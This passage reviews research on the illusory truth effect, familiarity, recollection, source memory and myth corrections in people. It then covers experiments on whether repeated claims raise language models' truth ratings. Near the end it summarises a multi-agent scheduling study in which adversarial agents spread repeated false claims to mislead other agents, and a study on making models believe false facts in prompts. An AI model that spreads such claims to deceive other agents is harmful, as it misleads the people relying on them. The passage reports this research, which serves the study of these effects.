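| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 75% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 72% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 71% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 61% |

The effect of repetition shrank with each longer delay but was still detectable after a month. Ratings of new statements hardly changed, so the decline came from lower ratings of repeated ones. The effect was largest when participants had just read the statements, when they should have found it easiest to attribute any feeling of ease to the earlier list. This fits poorly with the idea that people discount ease once its cause is obvious.

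Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found no steady decline across studies. The averages were 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 within a day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after longer delays. However, studies with different delays also differ in their statements, tasks and participants. Henderson and colleagues kept these the same, but their participants all took the tests in the same order and may have changed their approach with practice.

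### Claims that people know to be false

People judging obscure trivia have little to go on except how a statement feels. It would be more worrying if repetition also increased belief in claims that people could reject from memory, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* by comparing statements that participants probably knew enough to judge with statements that they probably didn't.

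Fazio and colleagues measured knowledge in two ways. The first used norms, which record how many people in an earlier sample answered a question correctly. They counted a fact as known if at least 60% of that sample had answered correctly. The second was a test after the experiment, in which each participant chose between the true and false versions of a statement. Repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew better by these measures. The researchers called this "knowledge neglect", meaning that people fail to use a fact they have stored.

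To find out how this happens, they compared two models of the steps between reading a statement and answering "true" or "false". Psychologists call such models multinomial processing trees, because each step branches into possible outcomes with a certain probability. Both of these models use three probabilities:

- K is the probability that the person retrieves the relevant fact and answers correctly.
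- F is the probability that the person relies on fluency and answers "true".
- G is the probability that the person, when guessing, answers "true".

In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and turn to fluency only if the search fails. If neither gives an answer, they guess. The probability of calling a false statement true is then

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

In the fluency-first model, a statement that feels easy gets the answer "true" before the person has consulted any facts. They search their memory only if fluency doesn't settle the matter, and the probability becomes

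F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that guesses are evenly split, so that G is 0.5, and that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. With these invented numbers, the models make the following predictions for false statements:

| Probability of retrieving the fact (K) | Model | Called true when new | Called true when repeated | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Knowledge first | 44% | 52% | 8 points |
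| 0.2 | Fluency first | 46% | 58% | 12 points |
| 0.9 | Knowledge first | 5.5% | 6.5% | 1 point |
| 0.9 | Fluency first | 14.5% | 33.5% | 19 points |

The two models make similar predictions when people rarely know the answer. When people nearly always know it, repetition should hardly matter if knowledge comes first, but should matter a great deal if fluency does. True statements can't distinguish the models, because both give the same probability of answering "true", 1 − (1 − K)(1 − F)(1 − G). The best test is therefore a statement that almost everyone knows is false.

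Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that this comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model for two reasons. The first is that many different pairs of values for that model's fluency and guessing parameters, F and G, fit the data equally well, because fluency and guessing both come after a failed memory search and both can produce the answer "true". Shechter and Klauer replaced these parameters with a single baseline and an added boost for repeated statements.

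Shechter and Klauer's other objection is that the original model assumed people were equally likely to use their knowledge on true and false statements. A true statement closely matches the fact in memory, which helps people recall it. A false statement matches it less well, and people who do recall the fact must still notice the conflict. For example, a person who reads that nocturnal desert animals sleep at night has to recall that they sleep during the day and then spot the contradiction. Shechter and Klauer therefore allowed K to be lower for false statements.

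With these changes, neither model clearly outperformed the other across seven existing data sets, including the two from Fazio and colleagues. Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments, with 324 participants in all, to distinguish between the models. In the first, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were and then judged whether 120 statements were true or false. The statements were divided equally among truths, plausible falsehoods and falsehoods so implausible that people should reject them easily. The repetition effect was 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones.

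The knowledge-first model fit the answers better than the fluency-first model. Shechter and Klauer measured the mismatch between each model and the answers with a statistic called G², which for a correct model should on average equal the number of constraints tested. G² was 0.5 for the knowledge-first model, with one constraint, and 30.0 for the fluency-first model, with two. Implausible statements might feel less fluent and gain less fluency from repetition, so Shechter and Klauer also tested a fluency-first model that allowed for this. Its G² was still 12.9, with one constraint.

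The second experiment kept the statements the same and varied how easily participants could recall the relevant fact. Before judging the claim that a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine, some of the 126 German students read "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not", while others read something irrelevant. The helpful sentences made answers much more accurate, but they did not reliably reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, with a G² of 13.1 against 47.1 for the other model. But this time even the better model fitted poorly, since a good fit would have given a G² of about 2. One reason is that repetition had a larger effect on true statements than on false ones, which neither model predicts.

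These results challenge the idea that fluency overrides knowledge, but repetition may still affect belief in claims that people "know" to be false. Under the 60% norm, up to 40% of people might not know the answer. Choosing between a true and a false version is also easier than judging the false one alone, so someone can pass the knowledge test and still fail to retrieve the fact when it would protect them. In the knowledge-first model, people then rely on fluency. In the first experiment, repetition slightly increased belief even in the implausible falsehoods.

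### Ratings, confidence and belief

A higher truth rating could mean that someone now believes a claim, or just that the claim feels right when it comes up again. Confidence ratings give some evidence about which is happening. *The illusory certainty* (Annika Stump, Andreas Voss and Jan Rummel, 2024) combined three data sets in which 247 students judged statements as true or false and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 6. The students did this ten minutes after first reading the statements and again a week later with different ones.

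After ten minutes, repetition raised students' confidence in their judgments by 0.6 to 0.7 points overall, and by 0.2 to 0.4 points when they judged the repeated statement false. After a week, the overall increase had fallen to between 0.15 and 0.3 points, and there was no increase for statements judged false. Whether a statement was actually true made no consistent difference. Repetition can therefore strengthen a rejection as well as an acceptance, at least for a short time, so a rise in confidence doesn't by itself show that people believe the claim more.

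Stump and colleagues suggest that a correction could therefore make people who reject it more confident in their original view, for example about vaccines. Their experiments can't establish this, because they used neutral trivia statements chosen to be hard to judge. Ye and colleagues note that, according to current evidence, corrections can work without strengthening belief in the false claims they repeat.

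Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, explain that the difference matters because an earlier reading that only makes a claim feel familiar has no consequences until the person meets the claim again. They therefore tested whether people draw conclusions from a premise they have merely read, as in the example of the astronauts and the space shuttle Columbia.

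Mikell and Powell wrote 24 pairs, each with a false premise and an "implied" statement that the premise suggested was true or false. In half of the pairs, the premise contradicted a true statement. In the other half, it supported another false one. For example, the premise that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 implies that it took place during the world wars, which it didn't. To separate belief from familiarity, they estimated two effects: a general rise after reading a related premise, and a shift up or down in line with what the premise implied.

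Each experiment used a different reading task to rule out other explanations. In the first, most participants took a true-or-false quiz, so they might have adjusted later answers to stay consistent with earlier ones. In the second, participants rated how interesting the premises were, and later judged all the implied statements before seeing any premise again. In the third, they chose which of two statements an average person would find more believable, with a reminder each time that the statements could be false.

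| Experiment | Reading task | Shift in line with the premise | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True-or-false quiz | 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.34 |
| 2 | Rating interest | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.56 |
| 3 | Choosing the more believable statement | 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.27 |

The numbers are coefficients from a model of the six-point ratings. Some participants in the first experiment read the same premises described as "facts", and their ratings shifted by 0.53. Reading a claim in a quiz had about a third as much influence as being told it was true. In the second experiment, the effect on the implied statements was not much smaller than the ordinary illusory truth effect on the premises, which was 0.52.

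This is good evidence that exposure can change more than how a sentence feels, but the change is small and the evidence is uneven. The intervals in the first and third experiments only just exclude zero. When Mikell and Powell reanalysed the third experiment with answers reduced to "true" or "false", the interval included zero (−0.03 to 0.30). Excluding people who suspected the purpose of the study made little difference. Participants may also have had a sensible reason to change their minds. If someone thought a claim unlikely and then saw it in a quiz where about half the statements were true, its appearance there would be weak evidence in its favour.

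Mikell and Powell measured ratings soon after the reading task, so their experiments don't show whether such beliefs last or affect what people do. Udry and Barber (2024) report in *The illusory truth effect* that repetition also makes people more willing to share news headlines. But a person deciding whether to share a headline is seeing it again, so a feeling of familiarity could explain their willingness without any lasting change in belief.

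## Experiments that separate familiarity, recollection and memory for sources in people

A person who calls a repeated statement true may remember reading it in an unreliable list, or may only feel they have come across it before. A truth rating doesn't distinguish these cases, so psychologists have looked for experiments in which familiarity and recollection lead to different answers.

### One memory process or two

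Yonelinas (2002), in *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity*, reviewed thirty years of research on dual-process models of recognition, which treat recollection and familiarity as separate processes. In Yonelinas's version, familiarity is a matter of degree, while recollection either succeeds or fails. Huang and Shanks set out the rival view that recognition can be explained by a single memory signal.

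Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022), in *Recognition Memory*, point to two results that go in opposite directions. Forcing people to answer quickly harms their memory for an item's context, such as which list it was on, more than their memory for whether they saw it at all. Over short delays, however, memory for the item fades faster than memory for its context. A single signal cannot easily explain both results, because anything that weakened recollection should also weaken familiarity.

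Confidence ratings provide other evidence. Suppose one group recognises 78% of the pictures it studied but also calls 35% of new pictures old, while another recognises 60% and calls only 10% of new pictures old. The first group may have better memories, or may just be readier to answer "old". Researchers therefore ask people how confident they are in each answer, and plot how correct recognitions and false alarms both increase as less confident answers are counted. The curve is usually lopsided, with more correct recognitions among the most confident answers than a simple one-signal model predicts. Recollection would explain this, because it makes people certain about some old items. But a one-signal model can also produce a lopsided curve if the signal's strength varies more among old items than among new ones.

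The dispute extends to the brain. Wixted and Squire (2010), in *The role of the human hippocampus in familiarity-based and recollection-based recognition memory*, discuss how far each process depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. The two processes are hard to compare because people often remember recollected items most strongly, so a region that is more active during recollection may be responding to the strength of the memory rather than to recollection itself.

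A mathematical model suggests why familiarity might be available when recollection is not. Cortes, Greve and colleagues (*Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory*, 2007) studied a network of N simplified neurons that stores M patterns in the connections between them. The network's "energy" is a single number computed from the neurons' states and connections. It averages −(N + M) for old patterns and −M for new ones, with a standard deviation of √(2M) in both cases. With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 stored patterns, the averages differ by 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 141, so old and new patterns are easy to tell apart.

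This network could distinguish old patterns from new ones until it had stored about N²/2 of them, or 500,000, by the criterion that Cortes and colleagues use. The number of patterns such a network can fully recall grows only in proportion to N. Familiarity needs one bit of information per pattern, old or new, whereas recall has to restore the whole pattern. Brains may work differently, but the calculation shows that a memory system can identify a pattern as old without being able to recall it.

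### Setting familiarity against recollection

Larry Jacoby's false-fame experiments gave people a task in which familiarity and recollection favored opposite answers. In the second experiment of *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized* (Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, 1989), 40 students read aloud a list of made-up or obscure names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. While reading, half of them also listened for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits. The researchers then told everyone that none of the names was famous, and asked them to pick out the famous people from a longer list that included both names they had read and new ones.

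Anyone who remembered reading "Sebastian Weisdorf" could be sure that he wasn't famous, but someone who only found the name familiar might conclude that he was. In a third experiment, with 32 students, the distraction came during the fame test instead.

| When the distraction came | Group | Old nonfamous names called famous | New nonfamous names called famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| While reading the list | Full attention | 19% | 31% |
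| While reading the list | Divided attention | 27% | 17% |
| During the fame test | Full attention | 13% | 18% |
| During the fame test | Divided attention | 28% | 14% |

Having read a name made students less likely to call it famous if they had read it with full attention, but more likely if they had been distracted. Distraction also reduced recognition of the names they had read from 63% to 30%, so the distracted students often lacked the memory that would have corrected the error.

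A weakness of the third experiment is that the researchers excluded 11 people who missed too many of the digit runs. People who did poorly on that task tended to judge the names as if they had not been distracted, perhaps because they kept checking their memory and neglected the digits. The effect therefore applies to people who actually divided their attention.

People's expectations also affect what they conclude from familiarity. Mahzarin Banaji describes an adaptation of the procedure in which people read the names of men and women and judged their fame one or two days later. They required less evidence to call a familiar male name famous than a familiar female one.

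Jacoby later turned the idea into a way of estimating how much each process contributes, called process dissociation. Suppose that people read some words and hear others. In an inclusion test, they should answer "old" to any word they met earlier. In an exclusion test, they should answer "old" only to words they heard, so recollecting that they read a word is a reason to reject it. Let R be the probability of recollecting a word that they read, and F the probability that it feels familiar enough to accept. The probabilities of answering "old" to such a word are

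inclusion: I = R + F(1 − R)

exclusion: E = F(1 − R)

In the inclusion test, people accept the word if they recollect it or find it familiar. In the exclusion test, they accept it only if they find it familiar but don't recollect it. The probability of recollection, R, is therefore the acceptance rate in the inclusion test minus the rate in the exclusion test, or I − E. Since E = F × (1 − R), the probability of familiarity is F = E ÷ (1 − R). If people accept 70% of the words in the inclusion test and 40% in the exclusion test, then R = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 and F = 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.57.

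Jacoby and colleagues had already done a similar calculation for false fame. They divided the rate of calling old names famous by the share of old names that people failed to recognise, which gives 0.19 ÷ 0.37 = 0.51 with full attention and 0.27 ÷ 0.70 = 0.39 with divided attention. The corresponding rates for new names that people did not mistake for old ones were 0.31 and 0.19. Reading a name earlier, but not recognising it, therefore raised the rate by 20 percentage points in both groups, which suggests that distraction reduced recollection and left familiarity intact.

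The equations assume that R and F are independent, so that a word is equally likely to feel familiar whether or not the person recollects it. Many psychologists doubt this, since an event that leaves a vivid memory could also leave a strong sense of familiarity. The assumption can change the conclusion. If distraction changed the invented scores above to 61.4% for inclusion and 51.4% for exclusion, R would fall from 0.30 to 0.10. The table shows what would happen to F under three assumptions.

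| Assumption about recollected words | F with full attention | F with distraction |
|---|---|---|
| As likely to feel familiar as other words | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Always feel familiar | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Never feel familiar | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The same answers could mean that distraction leaves familiarity unchanged, reduces it or increases it. Dodson and Johnson (1996), in *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory*, also questioned the assumption that familiarity works automatically. In their first experiment, estimates of familiarity changed with the mix of old words in the test and with whether people's attention was divided while they took it. The false-fame reversal is better supported than these estimates because it appears in the raw answers.

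Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci applied the same logic to truth in 1992, in the experiments where one voice spoke true statements and another spoke false ones. Listeners could accept a statement from the "true" voice because they remembered the voice or because the statement felt familiar. Only familiarity could lead them to accept a statement from the "false" voice, since remembering that voice was a reason to reject it. People often rated these statements truer than new ones, which suggests that familiarity was responsible. When conditions made the voice harder to recollect, the estimated influence of recollection fell and that of familiarity stayed the same. These results fit the idea that familiarity produces the illusory truth effect and recollection reduces it, though the estimates again assume that the two processes are independent.

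Recollection can also increase belief. Filiz (2021), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on the Illusory Truth Effect*, taught people which categories some invented words belonged to, then asked them to judge new details about those words. Only reading the category statements beforehand did not make the details seem truer. The details did seem truer when people had practised recalling the categories, and these people considered whether a detail fitted the category they remembered. A person can therefore accept a claim because it agrees with something they recollect, as Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory would predict.

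### Working out where a memory came from

Process dissociation treats recollection as something that either happens or doesn't. But a person may remember that a claim came from a woman without remembering which woman, or remember a headline's layout but not the newspaper. The source-monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out in 1993, describes how people use this kind of partial evidence.

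Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and details of place and time than memories of one's own ideas, which tend to contain more traces of the effort of thinking. People often use such features to judge where a memory came from, quickly and without noticing. They can also reason deliberately, for instance that they could not have heard a story at a party they missed. Errors become more likely when sources resemble each other, when details have faded, or when a person has no reason to check carefully. People may then rely on familiarity or ease instead.

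The source-monitoring account offers an explanation of the misinformation effect, in which misleading information after an event changes what people report about the event. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, people saw slides of a car at a stop sign and then answered a question that mentioned a yield sign. Many later chose the slide with the yield sign as the one they had seen. On this account, they remembered the yield sign from the question and mistook it for part of the slides.

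Some participants may never have noticed the original sign and trusted the question. To rule this out, Lindsay told participants in a 1990 experiment that nothing in a misleading narrative was correct, so they should not report any detail they remembered from it. They followed this instruction when the narrative and the slides were easy to tell apart, but when the two were hard to tell apart, they still reported some of the false details as things they had seen.

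People's errors also depend on what they are asked. Lindsay and Johnson found in 1989 that people who accepted misleading details in an ordinary recognition test did not make the same error when the test asked where each detail came from. Similarly, Jacoby and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to recognise a name when asked to than to use that recognition spontaneously while judging fame. So a person who can name a claim's unreliable source when asked may still fail to think of it while judging the claim.

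In the 1940s and 1950s, Carl Hovland and colleagues proposed that a message from an untrustworthy source could persuade people little at first but more later, once they no longer connected it with the source. This is called the sleeper effect. The strong version of the claim is that agreement rises over time among people who distrusted the source. A shrinking gap between them and people who trusted the source is not enough to show this, because the gap can also shrink when agreement declines among those who trusted it.

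The strong version was hard to reproduce. In 1974 Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald reported a series of failed attempts and asked whether researchers should abandon the effect. In 1988 Anthony Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues reported that they could produce it reliably if people attended to the arguments, learned only afterwards that the source was unreliable, and immediately rated the source's trustworthiness. They argued that the message and the warning both lose influence over time, but that the warning loses it faster. The effect therefore seems to be real but only under particular conditions, and few warnings outside a laboratory are likely to meet all of them.

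### Warnings that people remember as endorsements

If a warning fades faster than the claim it concerns, then repeating the warning could do harm. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, tested this on 32 people aged 18 to 25 and 32 people aged 71 to 86. They read health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Half of the claims appeared once and half appeared three times, always with the same label. Either half an hour or three days later, participants saw these claims among new ones and had to answer "true", "false" or "new". (All the claims were in fact true according to medical websites, because the researchers did not want to teach people false health information.)

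After half an hour, the older adults called 28% of the "false" claims true if they had seen the label once and 17% if they had seen it three times. After three days, they were instead more likely to call a claim true if they had seen it labelled false three times rather than once. Since repetition had helped them at first, they must have learned the labels and then forgotten them.

Skurnik and colleagues see this as evidence against Gilbert's theory that people initially believe every idea and have to tag the false ones. Repeating the label should make the tag more likely to stick, which would help after three days as well as after half an hour. A defender of Gilbert could reply that tags also fade, but would still have to explain why three warnings left people worse off than one after three days. Skurnik and colleagues attribute this to the extra repetitions making the claim more familiar.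 Their explanation assumes that familiarity outlasts memory for context over several days, although Yonelinas and colleagues report that familiarity fades faster over brief delays.

The result became a popular argument against repeating myths to correct them, but it supports that advice only weakly. The study spread 64 people over two age groups and two delays, which left only about 16 in each combination. The reversal also comes from comparing three warnings with one, so it can't show that warnings do more harm than no warning. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition of a "familiarity backfire effect", in which belief must rise above its level before the correction or above that of a control group.

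Later studies have mostly not found such an effect. In *Qualifying the Familiarity Backfire Effect*, on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, Briony Swire describes an experiment with 124 adults over 50, some of whom rated their beliefs three weeks after a correction. Belief in the myths stayed well below its original level, even when the correction gave little detail. These participants could be up to two decades younger than Skurnik's, so the experiment doesn't rule out a backfire effect among the very old.

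Studies of vaccine myths have produced a similar dispute. Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017), in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, found that presenting the myths alongside the facts increased false beliefs compared with a control group. Ecker and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the study and added a condition that only restated the myths and labelled them false, which should have been the most likely to backfire. None of the conditions increased misconceptions relative to the control group or to participants' earlier beliefs. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' pooled finding that statements presented with cues that they were false seemed less true than new statements.

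Familiarity can partly weaken a correction even when the correction doesn't backfire. Stephan Lewandowsky argues on Shaping Tomorrow's World that researchers should look for signs of this in studies that found no backfire. He also describes an experiment in which a detailed warning, given before people read any misinformation, greatly reduced their later reliance on it. He and his colleagues suggested that the warning helped people label the information as false and recall that label later.

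### Feeling that one knows an answer

Familiarity also affects what people think they know. Someone asked for the name of Napoleon's dentist may feel for a moment that they know it, because they have read so much about Napoleon. Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for the sense that an answer is in memory before one has retrieved it. One explanation is that people detect the stored answer, and another is that they respond to how familiar the question is.

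Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter separated these explanations in 1992 with arithmetic problems that were too hard to solve at a glance. Participants had less than a second to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it, and then had to produce it. As problems were repeated, participants learned some of the answers and chose to retrieve them more often. Up to this point, both explanations predict the same result, because repetition makes a problem more familiar and also helps people learn its answer.

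The researchers then kept the numbers from a practised problem and changed the operation, as if someone who had practised 23 × 27 now saw 23 + 27. Participants could not have learned the new answer during the experiment, but they still tended to choose retrieval, especially when they had seen the numbers more often. Their quick feeling of knowing tracked their familiarity with the terms of the question, not with the answer.

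This result concerns a judgement people make before they have had time to search their memory. Asher Koriat has argued that, during a search, the feeling of knowing depends on how much information comes to mind, whether or not it is correct. The two accounts may describe successive stages. In both, the feeling is an inference from other evidence, and it is often right because people tend to know more about subjects they have come across many times. It misleads people who have come across a subject many times but never learned the particular fact.

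### Remembering who had an idea

Writing with a chatbot creates a new source-monitoring problem, because people may later have to say which ideas and sentences were their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence about each idea. At both stages, participants alternated between working alone and using a chatbot, so sometimes the idea came from the chatbot and the sentence from the participant, or the reverse.

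About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. If they remembered working on a sentence, they had to say whether they had produced its idea and wording alone or with AI. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
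| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People were worst at identifying the source of ideas that came from the chatbot but that they had put into their own words. They did worse than guessing because they tended to claim these ideas as their own, rather than merely forgetting the source. The test showed them the sentences but not the original ideas, and many seem to have judged who had the idea by who seemed to have written the sentence. More than half reported using clues such as tone, grammar or length.

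Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a multinomial model, which separates remembering from guessing. They used it to estimate that people who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When people guessed, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences. The model uses one guessing rate for all ideas, so it cannot fully capture guesses about an idea's source that depend on who wrote the sentence.

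When the idea and the sentence came from different sources, participants were about as confident in their wrong answers about the idea as in their right ones. Overall, they overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

The experiment can't show that an AI partner confuses people more than a human one would, because no participant worked with a human partner. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier work in which people claimed other people's contributions as their own after solving puzzles or brainstorming together. Some of the gap may also come from how participants used the chatbot. They typed their own ideas and sentences in full but had to copy the chatbot's text and could edit it only by deleting, and people generally remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read.

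## Repeated claims and source judgements in prompted language models

Few experiments have directly tested whether repeating a claim in a prompt makes a language model rate it as truer.

### An early test on GPT-3

In early 2023, Lewis Griffin and colleagues compared 1,000 people in Britain with 1,000 simulated participants for *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*. Each simulated participant was a separate run of text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers wrote 100 new statements, such as "Death Metal is very popular in Finland" and "London is closer to New York than to Rome".

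Both groups first rated 32 statements, each on one of four six-point scales: how true, interesting, important or cheerful it was. They then rated a second set of 32. Half of these were repeated from the first set and rated on either the same scale or a different one. If repetition raised ratings on every scale, the cause might be mere exposure or a general drift towards higher numbers. An illusory truth effect should appear only on the truth scale.

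GPT-3 kept no memory from one prompt to the next, so the second prompt began with a list of the model's earlier ratings. For example, the list might include an interest rating of 2 for "Most frogs are green".

Griffin and colleagues described the effect of repetition with the equation

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

where r is a statement's average rating when it is new, r′ is its average rating after an earlier exposure, and 3.5 is the midpoint of the scale. The offset is the rise for a statement that starts at the midpoint. The tilt measures how the rise depends on the starting point. For truth, the model had an offset of 0.54 and a tilt of −0.18, so a statement that it would rate 2 when new rises to about 2.8, while one that it would rate 5 rises only to about 5.3.

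| Scale in the second round | Scale in the first round | Offset for people | Offset for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Different | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.39) | 0.54 (0.22 to 0.95) |
| Interest | Different | −0.03 (−0.29 to 0.21) | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.04) |
| Cheerfulness | Different | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.08) | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.20) |
| Importance | Different | −0.11 (−0.27 to 0.08) | 0.00 (−0.17 to 0.20) |
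| Truth | Truth | −0.07 (−0.27 to 0.13) | 0.00 (−0.36 to 0.44) |

The brackets give 95% intervals, widened to allow for the number of comparisons. In both groups, repetition raised truth ratings and had no reliable effect on the other three scales.

The effect also disappeared in both groups when participants rated truth twice. For people, this agrees with Ye and colleagues' pooled finding that judging truth at the first exposure weakens the effect. A simpler explanation for the model is that the second prompt displayed its earlier truth rating of the same statement, so it could repeat the number. The model's interval also includes a rise of 0.44, so the result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect.

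The model resembled people more in how its ratings changed than in the ratings themselves. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, or "definitely true", while people gave it 2.0. The size of the repetition effect also varied more between statements for the model than for people, and Griffin and colleagues caution that different statements might have given different results.

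### Four newer models in a simulated news feed

In September 2026, Azza Bouleimen, Nicolò Pagan and Anikó Hannák reused the 100 statements in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* to test four small models: Gemma-3-4b, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5-nano. They prompted each model to act as a user of the social network X and showed it five feeds of four posts each. One claim appeared in all five feeds, and 15 other statements appeared once each. The model chose whether to reshare, comment on or ignore each post. In the same conversation, it then rated the repeated claim and three claims it had not seen on a seven-point scale.

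Each of the 100 statements was used as the repeated claim with ten different selections of other posts. The researchers ran every conversation three times for each of the four scales. They tested GPT-5-nano at one temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) and the other models at two. This produced 336,000 ratings.

The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated claims than for unseen ones. The estimates come from a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that accounts for differences between statements and between feeds.

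| Scale | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Cheerfulness | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues see an illusory truth effect in Gemma, whose truth ratings rose more with repetition than its ratings on the other three scales. Qwen had the largest rise in truth ratings, but they class its result as mere exposure because its ratings rose on all four scales, and more on importance than on truth. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. Repetition lowered GPT-5-nano's interest ratings but did not affect its truth ratings.

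The contrast between Gemma and Qwen depends on how the data are analysed. Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted the equation from the GPT-3 experiment, with 4 as the midpoint of the longer scale. At the higher temperature, Gemma's offset was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance, and Qwen's were similar, at 0.91 and 1.00. Both models had smaller offsets for interest and cheerfulness.

The two methods give different results for Gemma because its truth and importance ratings of new claims started at different points. The offset is the rise for a claim that starts at the midpoint, while the mixed-effects model estimates the average rise over all claims. Gemma rated unseen claims 4.49 for importance on average and 3.82 for truth, and its importance ratings rose much less when they started high (a tilt of −0.55). The equation therefore predicts an average rise in importance of 0.88 − 0.55 × 0.49,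 or 0.61, which matches the mixed-effects estimate. For truth, where the tilt was −0.37, it predicts 0.87 + 0.37 × 0.18, or about 0.94. Most of the gap between the average rises in truth and importance therefore comes from their different starting points.

Importance ratings may also be a poor comparison, because a statement's importance can depend on whether it is true. One of the statements, "Malicious aliens are intent on invasion", matters a great deal only if it is true. If repetition makes a model treat such a claim as more likely, the model should also rate it as more important. Qwen's result could then include an effect on judged truth, even though the usual rule classes it as mere exposure.

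The two models differed on the ten statements that were opinions, such as "Bob Dylan is not a good singer". Repetition raised Qwen's truth ratings of these statements by 0.50 but did not reliably change Gemma's (−0.10). This supports the idea that Gemma's effect is more specific to factual claims, although ten statements are too few to confirm it.

Llama's small rise in truth ratings is less certain than it looks. Bouleimen and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same conversation gave practically identical ratings, yet their main analysis counts all three runs as separate data. This makes standard errors too small by a factor of up to 1.7. Llama's rise was 3.5 times its standard error, and a correction could reduce this to about 2, which is borderline. For Gemma and Qwen the ratio was above 35, so the correction would hardly matter.

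The experiment also gives some evidence that repetition raises ratings for claims a model would normally reject. According to the equation, if Gemma would rate a claim 2 ("probably false") when new, the rating rises to about 3.6, close to "uncertain", after five appearances. But a low initial rating doesn't show that the model could give the correct fact if asked. Fazio and colleagues tested people for the correct fact separately, but neither this study nor the one on GPT-3 included such a test.

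The design has two limitations. It compares five appearances of a claim with none, so it can't show the effect of a single appearance. Ratings also depended heavily on the choice of surrounding posts, which accounted for about 25% of the variation, as much as the choice of claim did. Repetition, the rating scale and the choice of model together explained only 6%.

### Why a repeated claim might get a higher rating

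Truth ratings could rise for several reasons that have little to do with fluency. For example, the model may be imitating people, which Griffin and colleagues call the "parrot" explanation. If people's writing contains traces of how they become surer of things they hear repeatedly, a model trained on that writing could reproduce the pattern. The news-feed experiment encourages such imitation because its prompt tells the model to behave as a social media user. Running the same feeds without that instruction would help show how much the instruction matters.

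A model can play along with a falsehood in its prompt without believing it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a belief rate of only 9% when an ordinary model answered simple questions about false facts in its prompt. Extra training on 100 other facts raised the rate to 65%. The effects in the news-feed experiment were also modest when measured as belief, since Gemma's average truth rating moved from just below "uncertain" to just below "possibly true".

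A model might also treat repetition as endorsement. If a claim keeps appearing in a feed, several users may have posted it, and independent reports are a reason to believe it. The feeds didn't show who posted the claims, so five posts could have come from five sources or one.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) gives an example of false claims working in roughly this way. Several language-model agents were scheduling meetings through shared message boards, and adversarial agents falsely claimed that one participant would be travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the question again with different messages removed.

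| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single message that the answer depended on most | 50% |
| Randomly chosen messages, as many as in the last row | 41% |
| The repeated false claims | 2% |

Removing one message made little difference because the remaining copies still supported the false answer. But removing every copy also removes the claim itself, so we can't tell from these figures whether repeating a claim persuades a model more than stating it once. The agents also had some reason to trust a message about a colleague's travel plans.

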